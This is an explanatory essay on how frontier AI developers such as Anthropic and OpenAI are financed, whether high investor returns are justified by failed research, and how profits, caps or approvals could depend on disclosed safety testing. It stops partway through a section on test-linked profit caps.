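# Paying the developers of high-risk AI: whether they need high returns, and whether returns can depend on safety testing

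## Two kinds of risk, and who is paid for bearing them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They spend billions of dollars on research before they know whether customers will pay for the result, and most of what they try never becomes a product. Their finished models can also harm people who have no stake in the company. Economists, lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how these companies should earn their money. Some argue that investors will supply the capital only if the successes pay very well. Others want profits, public money or permission to sell to depend on disclosed safety testing. A safety test is a defined procedure for checking whether a model can do, or tends to do, specified harmful things. Testing is disclosed when its method and results, including bad ones, go to a regulator or the public.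 The dispute is about returns to companies and their investors, not staff pay.

"High-risk" has two meanings in this debate. Financial risk is the chance that investors lose their money. Danger to others is the chance that a system harms people outside the company and its investors. Frontier models tend to carry a lot of both, which is why people easily switch between them mid-argument.

### An example with two projects

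Take a company with two projects, each costing $100 million. The figures are illustrative.

In the battery project, engineers train a model to propose new battery materials. The project has a one in ten chance of success, which would bring in $1.2 billion two years later. If it fails, the investors lose everything they put in, but nobody else loses anything. In the coding project, they train an agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on its own, for customers who have already signed contracts. This project is almost certain to bring in $110 million. But an agent that can repair software can also find ways to break into it. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that criminals use the agent to do $50 billion of damage to hospitals, banks and households. The battery project then has high financial risk but poses almost no danger to others, while the coding project has little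 financial risk but could do others great harm.

The return on success is what an investment pays if it works, usually given as a multiple of the money put in. For the battery project it is twelve. The expected return is the average over all outcomes, including failures, weighted by their probability. The battery project costs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of paying $1.2 billion, so its average payout is $120 million. That is an expected return of 20% over two years, or about 9.5% a year. It is much lower than the return on success because ten such projects cost $1 billion, and on average only one of them pays.

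Whether 9.5% is enough depends on the cost of capital, which is the yearly expected return that investors require before they commit money. The battery project goes ahead if they require 8%, but not if they require 12%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays lenders rates within this range. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that the chipmaker Broadcom uses to cover Anthropic's chip rent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts the going rate on the company's junior debt, which a borrower repays after its other debts, at around 8.5%. Shareholders are repaid only after all lenders, so they normally require a higher return.

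The investors in the coding project make a safe $10 million, while the people exposed to its misuse carry an expected loss of $50 million (a thousandth of $50 billion) and receive nothing for it. Economists call such a loss an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction. Investors will gladly fund the project even though, leaving aside what the customers gain, it makes the world $40 million poorer on average.

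A high return on the battery project compensates its investors for the risk of losing their money. Nobody in the example is paid for bearing the danger of the coding project. A higher return on that project would go to its investors, who do not bear the danger, and would attract more investment without making misuse less likely. Even if failed experiments justify high profits, those profits would not reduce the danger to others.

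The coding project has a real counterpart. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 manipulating its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets around the world. The group succeeded in a limited number of cases, according to the article. The targets bore this danger whether or not they had ever bought anything from Anthropic. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for the odds of something far worse, and the one-in-a-thousand figure above is not an estimate of them.

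### Where a developer's money comes from

In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that a company must issue before selling shares to the public. The prospectus gives the clearest view so far of how a frontier developer covers its costs, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* sets out the main ways it does so.

Equity investors buy shares, which the company does not have to repay, and profit only if the shares gain value or pay dividends. Some of the largest investors are also suppliers: Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both rent computing power to it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy a further $26 billion of shares when Anthropic joined the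 stock market in November 2026. An investor that is also a supplier can earn money both from its shares and from the chips or cloud services it sells to the developer, which complicates any claim about how high the return on the shares has to be.

Convertible notes are loans that the investor can swap for shares. The holder keeps a lender's claim if the company does badly, and can convert to share in the gains if it does well. Those gains can be large. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic position in the first quarter of 2026. Of that, $12.3 billion came from a revaluation, which Amazon attributed to a new funding round and the conversion of some of its notes.

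Cloud and chip contracts commit AI developers to future payments, much as debt does in other industries. Under contracts that Hindustan Times listed, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft another $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic also rents some of its chips from a separate company set up to borrow money and buy them, and Broadcom backs the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion. Lenders and suppliers therefore share the financial risk with shareholders.

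The remaining channel is revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that about 80% of it came from business customers who pay according to use, and that many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Having fixed bills while customers are free to leave is a clear example of financial risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company that buys capacity for tenfold annual revenue growth and gets fivefold growth goes bankrupt.

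### From experiment to revenue

The timing of spending and revenue matters as much as the amounts. A developer first reserves computing capacity. Anthropic links its present revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Researchers then run many small experiments and drop most of the ideas they try. The remaining ideas go into a large training run, followed by further training that teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test the model before the developer decides whether to release it. Customers start to pay only after the release, when work on the next model is already under way.

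Anthropic's accounts reflect this order. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers.

Testing before release therefore comes when the developer has spent most of what the model will cost to create and has earned nothing from it. A bad result means more training, a restricted release or no release, and the developer must still pay its cloud bills. Anthropic told prospective investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also warned that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according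 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic itself decides whether each model is safe enough to sell.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He may well mean it, but this is a promise by one executive at one company, whereas some of the commercial pressure is written into a contract. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Investors in this industry therefore already know how to make funding conditional on a measured result.

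### Gains and losses that fall on other people

All sides of the debate start from the same market failure. A developer keeps much of the gain from making its model more capable, through sales and a higher share price, but bears only part of the loss when the model's safety fails.

A developer does bear some of the risk that its AI causes harm. Anthropic warned investors that a failure to manage safety could damage its brand, finances and business, and people harmed by its models could sue. But limited liability caps what they can collect. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so once a company has paid out everything it owns, victims bear the remaining losses. Insurance may not cover those losses. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that it could face "potentially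 significant uninsured losses", a passage that The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* singled out. Prices don't reflect the risk of human extinction at all. thezvi remarked that if AI kills everyone, the company's shares and bonds "perform identically", so an investor has no reason to consider that outcome when choosing between them.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, made a related complaint about the prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He objected that harms to the public appear in it only as possible costs to Anthropic, and he proposed a second document, a public risk statement, to cover possible harms to everyone else. His description is fair, but a prospectus exists to inform investors, so leaving out other people's losses is poor evidence that the company ignores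 them. His examples also extend well beyond frontier AI. One is a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm that was not Anthropic's. Such cases do show that automated systems can harm people who had no part in the decision to use them.

The same imbalance affects how the company divides scarce computing power, money and skilled staff between safety research and model development. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety work are unclear. The Indian Express reported that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development. That figure alone doesn't show whether 6% is too little. The theory predicts only that a company that bears part of the losses from a failure will choose a lower share than one that bears all of them.

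Anthropic's legal form is meant to counteract this. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and a stated public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty affects what directors consider, but it does not set a price on harm or promise payment to anyone harmed.

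An opposite externality supports a more generous view of developers' profits, because much of the benefit of an innovation goes to people other than the innovator. Rivals learn from a published method or simply from seeing that something works. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, a group that probably includes other AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Customers also gain whenever the work a model does for them is worth more than its price. This gain is not strictly an externality, because customers are party to the sale, but it has the same effect on investment, since a developer deciding whether to fund a project counts only the benefit it can charge for.

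The size of the uncaptured part is hard to estimate. Anthropic cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and thought it was probably too low. Anthropic's own revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the forecast covers the whole industry over several years and a company selling shares had a strong incentive to cite it.

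The two externalities do not cancel out. Companies do too little research because others capture some of the benefits, and they release systems too early or with too little care because others bear some of the harm. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Higher profits for every successful model would encourage research but also raise the reward for hasty release. A flat tax on every model would discourage careful and careless developers alike. Safety research suffers from both problems because it prevents losses that would mostly fall on outsiders, and competitors can use the results for free once they are public.

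Governments and charities have two ways to fund work that the market underpays. Push funding, such as a grant to a university group to design a better test for cyber misuse, pays for effort in advance. The group keeps the money even if the test turns out to be useless, so the funder bears the financial risk. Pull funding, such as a prize for a model that withstands a specified set of attacks, is promised in advance but paid only when someone reaches a stated result. The developer bears the financial risk, so the prize has to be large. A team with one chance in ten of winning needs a prize of ten times its costs to break even on average.

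Five positions follow from this common ground.

1. Developers need high returns, because investors who pay for many failures will stop paying unless the rare success makes up for all of them.
2. The public should share in the gains and attach conditions to its money, since it helps to pay for the research and lives with the consequences.
3. Developers should be able to earn money for safety itself, through prizes or other pull funding, once someone independent has verified the result.
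4. Permission to sell should depend on testing, under an approval rule like the one for new medicines: until a regulator accepts the test results, the company may not sell the product.
5. Developers should pay for the danger they create, and those who test to a stated standard should get some relief, for instance a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a company that has met the standard.

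## The view that developers need high returns because most projects fail

Investors in research cannot tell beforehand which attempts will work, so each success has to earn back its own cost and the money lost on failures, plus a profit for the years of waiting. If a government or a company's own charter limits what a success may earn, the investors still bear every loss in full. Foreseeing this, they would put their money elsewhere, and the damage would be easy to miss because the projects they would have funded never started.

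Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that the promise of large rewards drives entrepreneurs to try new ideas. They describe how two venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, put $12.5 million each into Google in 1999. By 2005 one of them, Sequoia, had turned its stake into more than $4 billion, or 320 times its investment. In 1999 Google was the work of two students in a crowded market, and other investors had turned it down, so it is only in hindsight that the return looks far larger than was needed to persuade anyone to invest.

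### What a success has to pay

Suppose an investor puts in $1 and waits T years. With probability p the project succeeds and pays M dollars, and otherwise it pays nothing, so the average payout is p × M. At the cost of capital, r, the same dollar would have grown to (1 + r)^T elsewhere. The project is worth funding only if p × M is at least that much. The smallest acceptable multiple on success is therefore

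M = (1 + r)^T / p

At 12% a year, a dollar grows to $2.21 in seven years. To earn that rate on average, a project that is certain to succeed must return 2.2 times the money invested, and one with a one in ten chance of success must return 22 times if it succeeds.

| Chance of success | Multiple needed on success | Yearly return if the project succeeds | Expected yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2 | 12% | 12% |
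| 50% | 4.4 | 24% | 12% |
| 20% | 11 | 41% | 12% |
| 10% | 22 | 56% | 12% |

The last column is the same in every row. A high chance of failure calls for a high return on success, but not for a high expected return. Nine failures can justify a 22-fold gain on a success, but using them to justify an expected return of 56% a year counts them twice, because an expected return already includes the failures.

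This may also explain an old puzzle about venture capital. Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, cites surveys in which venture investors discount a company's forecast income at 35% to 50% a year, although their average returns are much lower. He points out that the forecasts may assume everything goes to plan. An investor who wants to earn 12% a year on average from companies with a one in five chance of success would have to demand a 41% annual return if the plan succeeds.

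The formula can also be used to judge a limit on profits. A cap of ten times the investment would make a project with a one in ten chance of success a bad investment, because investors would on average get back only what they put in, seven years later. If a success would pay 22 times the investment, a cap of a hundred times would make no difference. The effect of a cap like the one OpenAI once placed on its investors' profits therefore depends on the odds they faced when they invested. In practice, even a cap of 22 times would be too low, because successes vary in size. The cap would reduce the largest returns without raising the others, so the average success would pay less than 22 times the investment.

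Using the formula this way has two problems. First, nobody knows p, and a developer arguing for higher profits has a reason to quote a low estimate, since halving p doubles M. Second, the formula applies only to money that investors have not yet committed. Past investors need no further incentive, though a government that broke its promises to them would discourage future investors.

### How few investments produce the gains

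Kerr and colleagues traced American startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, yet they produced about half of all the money returned. The researchers had to assume many of the final values, which were missing, but a wide range of other assumptions gave similar results. Returns were even more lopsided in data from eleven early-stage venture firms that William Sahlman had analysed earlier, with 64% of investments losing money and 8% producing about 60% of the proceeds.

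If an investor put $1 million into each of a hundred startups and the whole portfolio doubled in seven years, the return would be 10.4% a year. In the proportions that Kerr and colleagues found, six startups would pay back $100 million, nearly 17 times what they received, and the other 94 would pay back the remaining $100 million. A cap of five times the investment in each startup would cut the six winners' payout to $30 million. The portfolio would then pay back $130 million, a return of 3.8% a year, which is less than half of what lenders earn on Anthropic's junior debt.

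Investors cannot avoid failures by funding only the good companies. At one successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion, the partners scored every company when they first invested in it. Kerr and colleagues compared those scores with the eventual returns and found a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The partners had given similar scores to the companies that later failed and those that did extremely well.

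The average return on investments is harder to establish. Outsiders learn a startup's value only when it raises new money, is sold or goes public, and startups that are doing well do these things more often. Cochrane studied 16,613 financing rounds from 1987 to June 2000. Investments in startups that were sold or went public had gained 698% on average. To estimate returns on the other startups, he modelled how the chance of a sale or listing rose with a startup's value. His corrected average was 59% a year.

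That is still very high, but a few enormous gains pull it up. Cochrane writes that venture investments "have a small chance of a huge payoff". When he averaged the logarithms of the returns, which gives the huge payoffs much less weight, he got 15% a year, close to the figure for large American companies over the same period. *Risk-Adjusting the Returns to Venture Capital* (Korteweg and Nagel, 2013) relaxed some of the statistical assumptions in earlier work and still found that investments in startups earned substantially more than their risk warranted.

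These are returns on individual companies, before the venture firm takes its share, which Cochrane puts at 2% to 3% of the fund each year and 20% to 30% of the profits. Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity*, looked at the returns left for the pension funds and other outside investors who supply most of the money. On average, venture funds paid them only about what the funds' exposure to the stock market would justify. The record therefore supports a very high return on success, although these investors have earned an ordinary return on average.

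### What an approved drug costs

Medicine is the other standard comparison, because drug companies also pay for many failures. In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) surveyed ten companies about the costs of 106 drugs, and counted spending on abandoned drugs as part of the cost of developing approved ones. The sample came from 1,442 compounds first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. By the end of 2013, regulators had approved 7.1% of these compounds and companies had abandoned about 80%. The other 12.6% were still in testing or under review, so the final success rate must lie between 7% and 20%. An earlier study by the same team found a rate of 21.5% for drugs that entered human testing between 1983 and 1994.

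Companies spent $1.395 billion per approved drug, including failures, in 2013 dollars. They spent much of it years before they could sell anything, so DiMasi and colleagues added the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, at 10.5% a year above inflation. This added nearly $1.2 billion, as if the companies had spent the whole $1.395 billion about six years before approval, and brought the cost to $2.558 billion. Research after approval raised it to $2.87 billion. If an approved drug is worth $2.558 billion before tax on the day of approval, its investors earn 10.5% a year above inflation on average, because the high return on the successful drug only covers the failures and the wait.

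Critics dispute both the method and the size of the figure. *Pharmaceutical Research Costs*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes how critics recalculated an earlier industry figure of about $1.3 billion. They first subtracted the cost of waiting, which was half of the total, and then tax breaks, which covered half of the remainder. Finally, they adjusted the result because the estimate covered only drugs developed in-house, the most expensive fifth of all new drugs, which brought it down to $90 million per drug.

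These deductions are not equally convincing. Investors give up other income while they wait, so leaving out the cost of waiting amounts to setting r to zero in the formula. Subtracting tax breaks is reasonable when measuring how much of its own money a company spent, though the company also pays tax on its profits. The point about in-house drugs still applies, because the 2016 study left out drugs that companies had licensed from others without full cost data. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the companies' figures are confidential. DiMasi's research centre, Tufts CSDD, has posted his detailed reply to a cancer patients' group that questioned the method. Drug companies partly fund the centre, although the researchers say this study had no outside funding.

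Drug development is also only loosely comparable to AI development. A drug that fails its trials is usually worth very little, whereas a developer that abandons a model keeps its chips, its staff and some of what they learned. If a failed project left behind assets worth half the original investment, the multiple of that investment that a success would need to return, given a one in ten chance of success, would fall from 22 to under 18.

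### Whether failure itself earns a premium

Much depends on the 12%. Standard portfolio theory gives a reason to doubt that risky research should have a higher cost of capital than safe research. An investor whose only project has a one in ten chance of success will probably lose everything, but an investor with small stakes in a thousand such projects can be fairly sure that between 80 and 120 will succeed, if their outcomes are independent. The second investor can treat failures as a predictable expense. Investors who spread their money like this need no extra return for the uncertainty of any one project, so they can outbid investors who do.

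Investing in many projects does not remove the risk of events that hit them all at once, such as a recession. According to the theory, only this shared risk raises the cost of capital. In Cochrane's data, stock market movements accounted for 7.5% of the variation in returns on a single venture investment, so investors could in principle have diversified away nearly all the rest. But venture investments tended to move about 1.7 times as far as the market, which is a good reason to require a higher return from them than from an average share.

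Ewens and colleagues reply that venture capital does not work as the theory assumes. Pension funds can spread their money widely, but they lack the time and skill to pick startups, so they hire managers. Because pension funds cannot check how hard a manager works, they pay largely by results. Overseeing startups takes so much time that a venture fund typically invests in no more than two dozen. If each company has a one in ten chance of success, a fund of that size has about an 8% chance of having no successes. Much of the manager's own wealth depends on the fund's results. Ewens and colleagues add that venture capitalists claim to use high discount rates even on their own internal projections, and over-optimistic business plans would not explain that.

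The managers make the startups compensate them for this risk. A manager agrees on a share of the profits with the outside investors before choosing any companies, so when a promising startup turns out to be riskier than usual, the manager insists on a lower price for its shares. The outside investors get the same low price, even though they did not need the discount. If the model is right, funds with more company-specific risk should pay their investors more.

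Ewens and colleagues tested this on 1,040 venture funds. After fees and adjusting for market movements, the riskiest 25% of funds earned 2.55% more than expected every three months, and the least risky 25% earned 1.6% less. The pattern held when they compared funds of similar size, age and investment stage. They acknowledge that their measure of company-specific risk may include some market risk that their model did not capture, though other ways of measuring the market gave nearly identical results. They also conclude that some projects never get funded even though they would be worth funding for a diversified investor.

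M depends heavily on how this dispute is resolved. A premium of 2.55% per quarter is a little over 10% a year. If investors wanted that on top of 12%, a project with a one in ten chance of success would have to pay about 40 times the investment instead of 22.

This reply fits a young AI startup with a few venture backers better than it fits Anthropic, whose shares anyone can now hold alongside thousands of other companies' shares. Anthropic's shareholders cannot easily diversify away the risk of a slump in demand for AI, which would hit developers, chipmakers and cloud companies together. A large developer that claims a high cost of capital has a better case if it cites this shared risk rather than its failed experiments.

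### Funding in stages

So far, the investor has paid everything at the start. Venture investors usually pay in instalments, and stop if early results are bad. Kerr and colleagues explain the advantage with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its average payout is $100, so nobody would fund it. But suppose an experiment could be run first, with a one in ten chance of a good result. A good result would raise the project's chance of success to 10%, and a bad one would lower it to zero. After a good result, the project would be worth $1,000 on average and still cost $110, a gain of $890. Since this happens one time in ten, the experiment is worth running if it costs less than $89.

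If the experiment costs $20, investors spend $31 on average, because they spend the further $110 in only one case out of ten. The project still fails 99 times out of 100, but most failures cost only $20. Ignoring the cost of waiting, investors need a success to bring in $3,100 to break even, compared with $11,000 if they had to commit everything at once.

Venture funds write this into their contracts. They tie each payment to a milestone, such as proof that the technology works, and often keep the right to replace the chief executive. Many also bring in a new investor at each round so that an outsider values the company afresh. Later rounds should therefore be safer, and Cochrane's figures are consistent with this. He found that 17% of first-round investments ended in a stock-market listing, compared with 31% of fourth-round investments, and his estimate of the average return fell from 71%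 to 51% a year.

Staging works well when early tests are cheap and informative. Kerr and colleagues note that industry observers thought the cost of setting up some kinds of software company had fallen from $5 million to under $50,000 in a decade. But investors in a new way of generating renewable power may have to build a large plant to find out whether it works, and most venture funds gave up on such projects after early losses. Staging can also cause a sound company to run out of money if markets worsen before its next funding round. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) argue that such costs affect which technologies startups pursue, as well as how many.

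Frontier AI development has features of both. Researchers can try out most ideas on small models, but a full training run is closer to building the plant. Suppose a developer runs a hundred experiments at $1 million each, and one of them leads to a $900 million training run that succeeds. The developer can truthfully say that 99% of its experiments failed, but only about 10% of its money went to failures. The p in the formula should reflect the money at risk, and we would need developers' accounts to find out what share of research spending ends up in released models. Long contracts, like Anthropic's for cloud capacity, make staging less valuable because they reduce the developer's freedom to stop.

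### Gains that innovators do not keep

Defenders of high returns also argue that innovators keep little of the value they create, a point that does not depend on how often projects fail. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products. If that share is typical, a developer's profits are small compared with the benefits to everyone else, and a policy that saves the public a dollar of those profits could cost it many dollars in lost innovation.

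The estimate is a stronger argument for more research than for higher profits. It is an average over half a century in which companies innovated a great deal while keeping about 2%, so it doesn't show how much more research they would have done if they had kept 4%. Governments can also pay for research through grants, without letting prices rise. Economists measure innovation mainly through productivity, which largely leaves out harms such as pollution.

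### When a success can also cause harm

To include danger to others, suppose that each success on average brings outsiders benefits worth S and does them harm worth H per dollar invested. Assume that failed projects harm nobody, because developers do not release them. Investors will fund the project if p × M is at least (1 + r)^T. The project is worth doing for society if p × (M + S − H) is at least that much. When M is just large enough to satisfy the investors, the two conditions differ only by the term S − H. The project is then worth doing if outsiders gain more than they lose, regardless of how many projects fail.

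Suppose a $100 million project has a one in ten chance of success and must therefore earn $2.2 billion if it works, and that success would bring outsiders another $2.2 billion. Their gain would far exceed an expected harm of $50 million, like that of the coding agent. But if the project had a one in twenty chance of causing $50 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $2.5 billion, and the project would do outsiders more harm than good. If the developer kept only 2.2% of the total gain, as in Nordhaus's estimate, outsiders would gain about $98 billion, and only something like a one in a hundred chance of a $10 trillion disaster would cancel that out. The argument from spillovers therefore holds for ordinary misuse, but for catastrophes it depends on how likely they are.

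Diversification makes investors' results more predictable, but funding more developers increases the danger to the public. If an investor backs ten developers, a single success can pay for nine failures. But if each developer has an independent one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the ten will cause one is about one in a hundred.

High rewards can also affect whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a company owns $10 billion and has a finished model that would earn it $2.2 billion. A late test suggests a 10% chance that the model will do $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose only the $10 billion it owns, so its expected loss is $1 billion and it gains by releasing the model. If the model would earn only $800 million, the company would do better not to release it. But a company that expects high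 profits for many years has more to lose from a disaster that puts it out of business. High returns therefore make a developer more careful if it has to survive to earn them, but less careful if they depend on releasing the next model.

Those who hold this view can fairly object that safety rules raise the return investors need. If a rule stopped one in five models that would otherwise have succeeded, the required multiple in the one-in-ten case would rise from 22 to nearly 28. A year's delay would raise it to about 25. Investors could accept either increase if the models that passed earned enough extra to cover it. A developer that skips the tests avoids both the delay and the risk of being stopped, so it has no claim to the larger multiple.

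## The view that the public should share the gains and attach conditions to its money

Investors who want 12% a year will fund a seven-year project with a one in ten chance of success if a success pays 22 times their money. If a success would pay 60 times their money, the extra 38 times could go to others and the investors would still fund the project. Economists call such a surplus a rent. People who want the public to share in AI profits argue that a rent pays for no extra research, and that the public has a good claim to it.

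The public's claim to a share of the gains rests partly on what it has contributed. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that generative models draw their value from data that people produced over centuries, and treats profit-sharing partly as compensation for that work. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues add in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) that humanity at large will have borne the risk of the innovations along the way.

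A large surplus may also add to the danger. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first, and one can raise its chance from 50% to 60% by skipping a month of safety tests. Skipping the tests also adds $500 million to its own expected losses if something goes wrong. If finishing first is worth $10 billion, the extra ten percentage points are worth $1 billion, so the developer skips the tests. If a limit on profits reduces the value of finishing first to $4 billion, the extra points are worth only $400 million, so the developer runs the tests.

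The surplus is hard to take fairly once a company has succeeded. People who buy shares at a valuation of $1 trillion have already paid for the expected profits, and may earn an ordinary return. The surplus has gone to founders, staff and early investors, some of whom have sold. A new limit would then fall largely on people who never received the surplus, so it makes sense to set the terms before the money comes in.

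### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake. Any returns above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while still serving its mission.

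OpenAI limited first-round investors to 100 times their money, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress, consistent with the required-multiple formula, in which the multiple falls as the odds of success improve. The formula also gives the lowest chance of success at which a capped investment is still worth making, again at 12% a year over seven years.

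| Cap on returns | Lowest chance of success investors could accept |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.2% |
| 20 times | 11% |
| 9 times | 25% |
| 5 times | 44% |

The first cap was therefore generous. An investor who thought OpenAI had a 97% chance of failing could still expect to earn more than 12% a year, provided a success was big enough to reach the cap. Investors who wanted a further 10% a year for risk they could not diversify away would have needed a 4% chance of success. Sequoia's investment in Google returned 320 times the money in about six years. Under such a cap, it would still have paid $1.25 billion, more than doubling in value every year on average.

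Later investors got different terms. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, explains that OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the individual investor. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". If he was right, anyone who thought OpenAI had less than about a one in four chance of success had no financial reason to invest.

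An investor's cap was the same whether OpenAI tested its models thoroughly or not at all. Safety was supposed to come from the nonprofit's control. Investors signed agreements that the mission came first, even at the expense of their stake, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the mission and investors' interests conflicted.

### Why OpenAI replaced the cap, and with what

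Altman told OpenAI employees in a May 2025 letter that the company would move to ordinary shares (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for the human-level systems it aims to build). He added that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. Fortune (2025) reported his view that better access to capital would also make acquisitions easier.

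The point about competition is only partly convincing. If many developers compete, prices fall and few investors earn very high returns, so a cap rarely reduces what they receive. That alone makes a cap unnecessary, not harmful. A cap harms a developer when its rivals offer uncapped shares, because an investor who thinks two developers have the same prospects will choose the uncapped one unless the capped one sells its shares for less. A cap on the whole industry would not put any single company at this disadvantage.

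OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. They all own the same type of stock, with no cap on returns. Weber, Renbarger and Dotan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Challenge* that Microsoft had agreed to reduce its stake from 32.5% in return for rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

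Whether the public gained from the new structure depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose that under the old structure investors and employees could have taken the first $1 trillion of value, and the nonprofit everything after that. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure, but its 26% stake under the new one would be worth $260 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old structure, compared with $1.3 trillion plus the value of the warrant under the new one. The two structures give the nonprofit the same amount at about $1.35 trillion. The public now gets a larger share if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but a much smaller share if it is an extraordinary one, which was the case the cap was meant for.

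The true break-even point is not public. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of OpenAI's original plan, notes that OpenAI disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the full terms of the warrant. The critics put the nonprofit's earlier direct stake at about 2%, on top of its right to all profits above the caps, and doubt that the new package is worth as much. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held shares it valued at about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares it valued at $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) announced that it would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The public gains little from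 a large stake until the owner sells shares or receives dividends, and then spends the money.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. The share price must rise tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. At 15% a year the warrant would be worthless, while at 20% the price would rise more than fifteenfold and the Foundation would get a lot of extra stock. A few weeks' delay for testing would hardly matter over 15 years, but years of caution might. The old structure had a similar problem, because a nonprofit that owns everything above a cap has the most to gain from enormous success.

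The attorneys general of Delaware and California made safety a condition of not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the same rule. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

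These powers are stronger than anything in the old profit cap, but they depend on the people who hold them. At first, all the Foundation's directors except the committee chair also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain points out that two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove company directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The published Delaware terms let the committee stop a model, but they don't specify any test that a model has to pass.

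### A cap that depends on tests

A cap on investors' returns could be tied directly to testing. For example, investors might always be allowed to earn up to ten times their money. The limit would rise to 25 times if an evaluator the company did not choose had run an agreed set of tests before every release and published the results, and the company had released no model that failed them.

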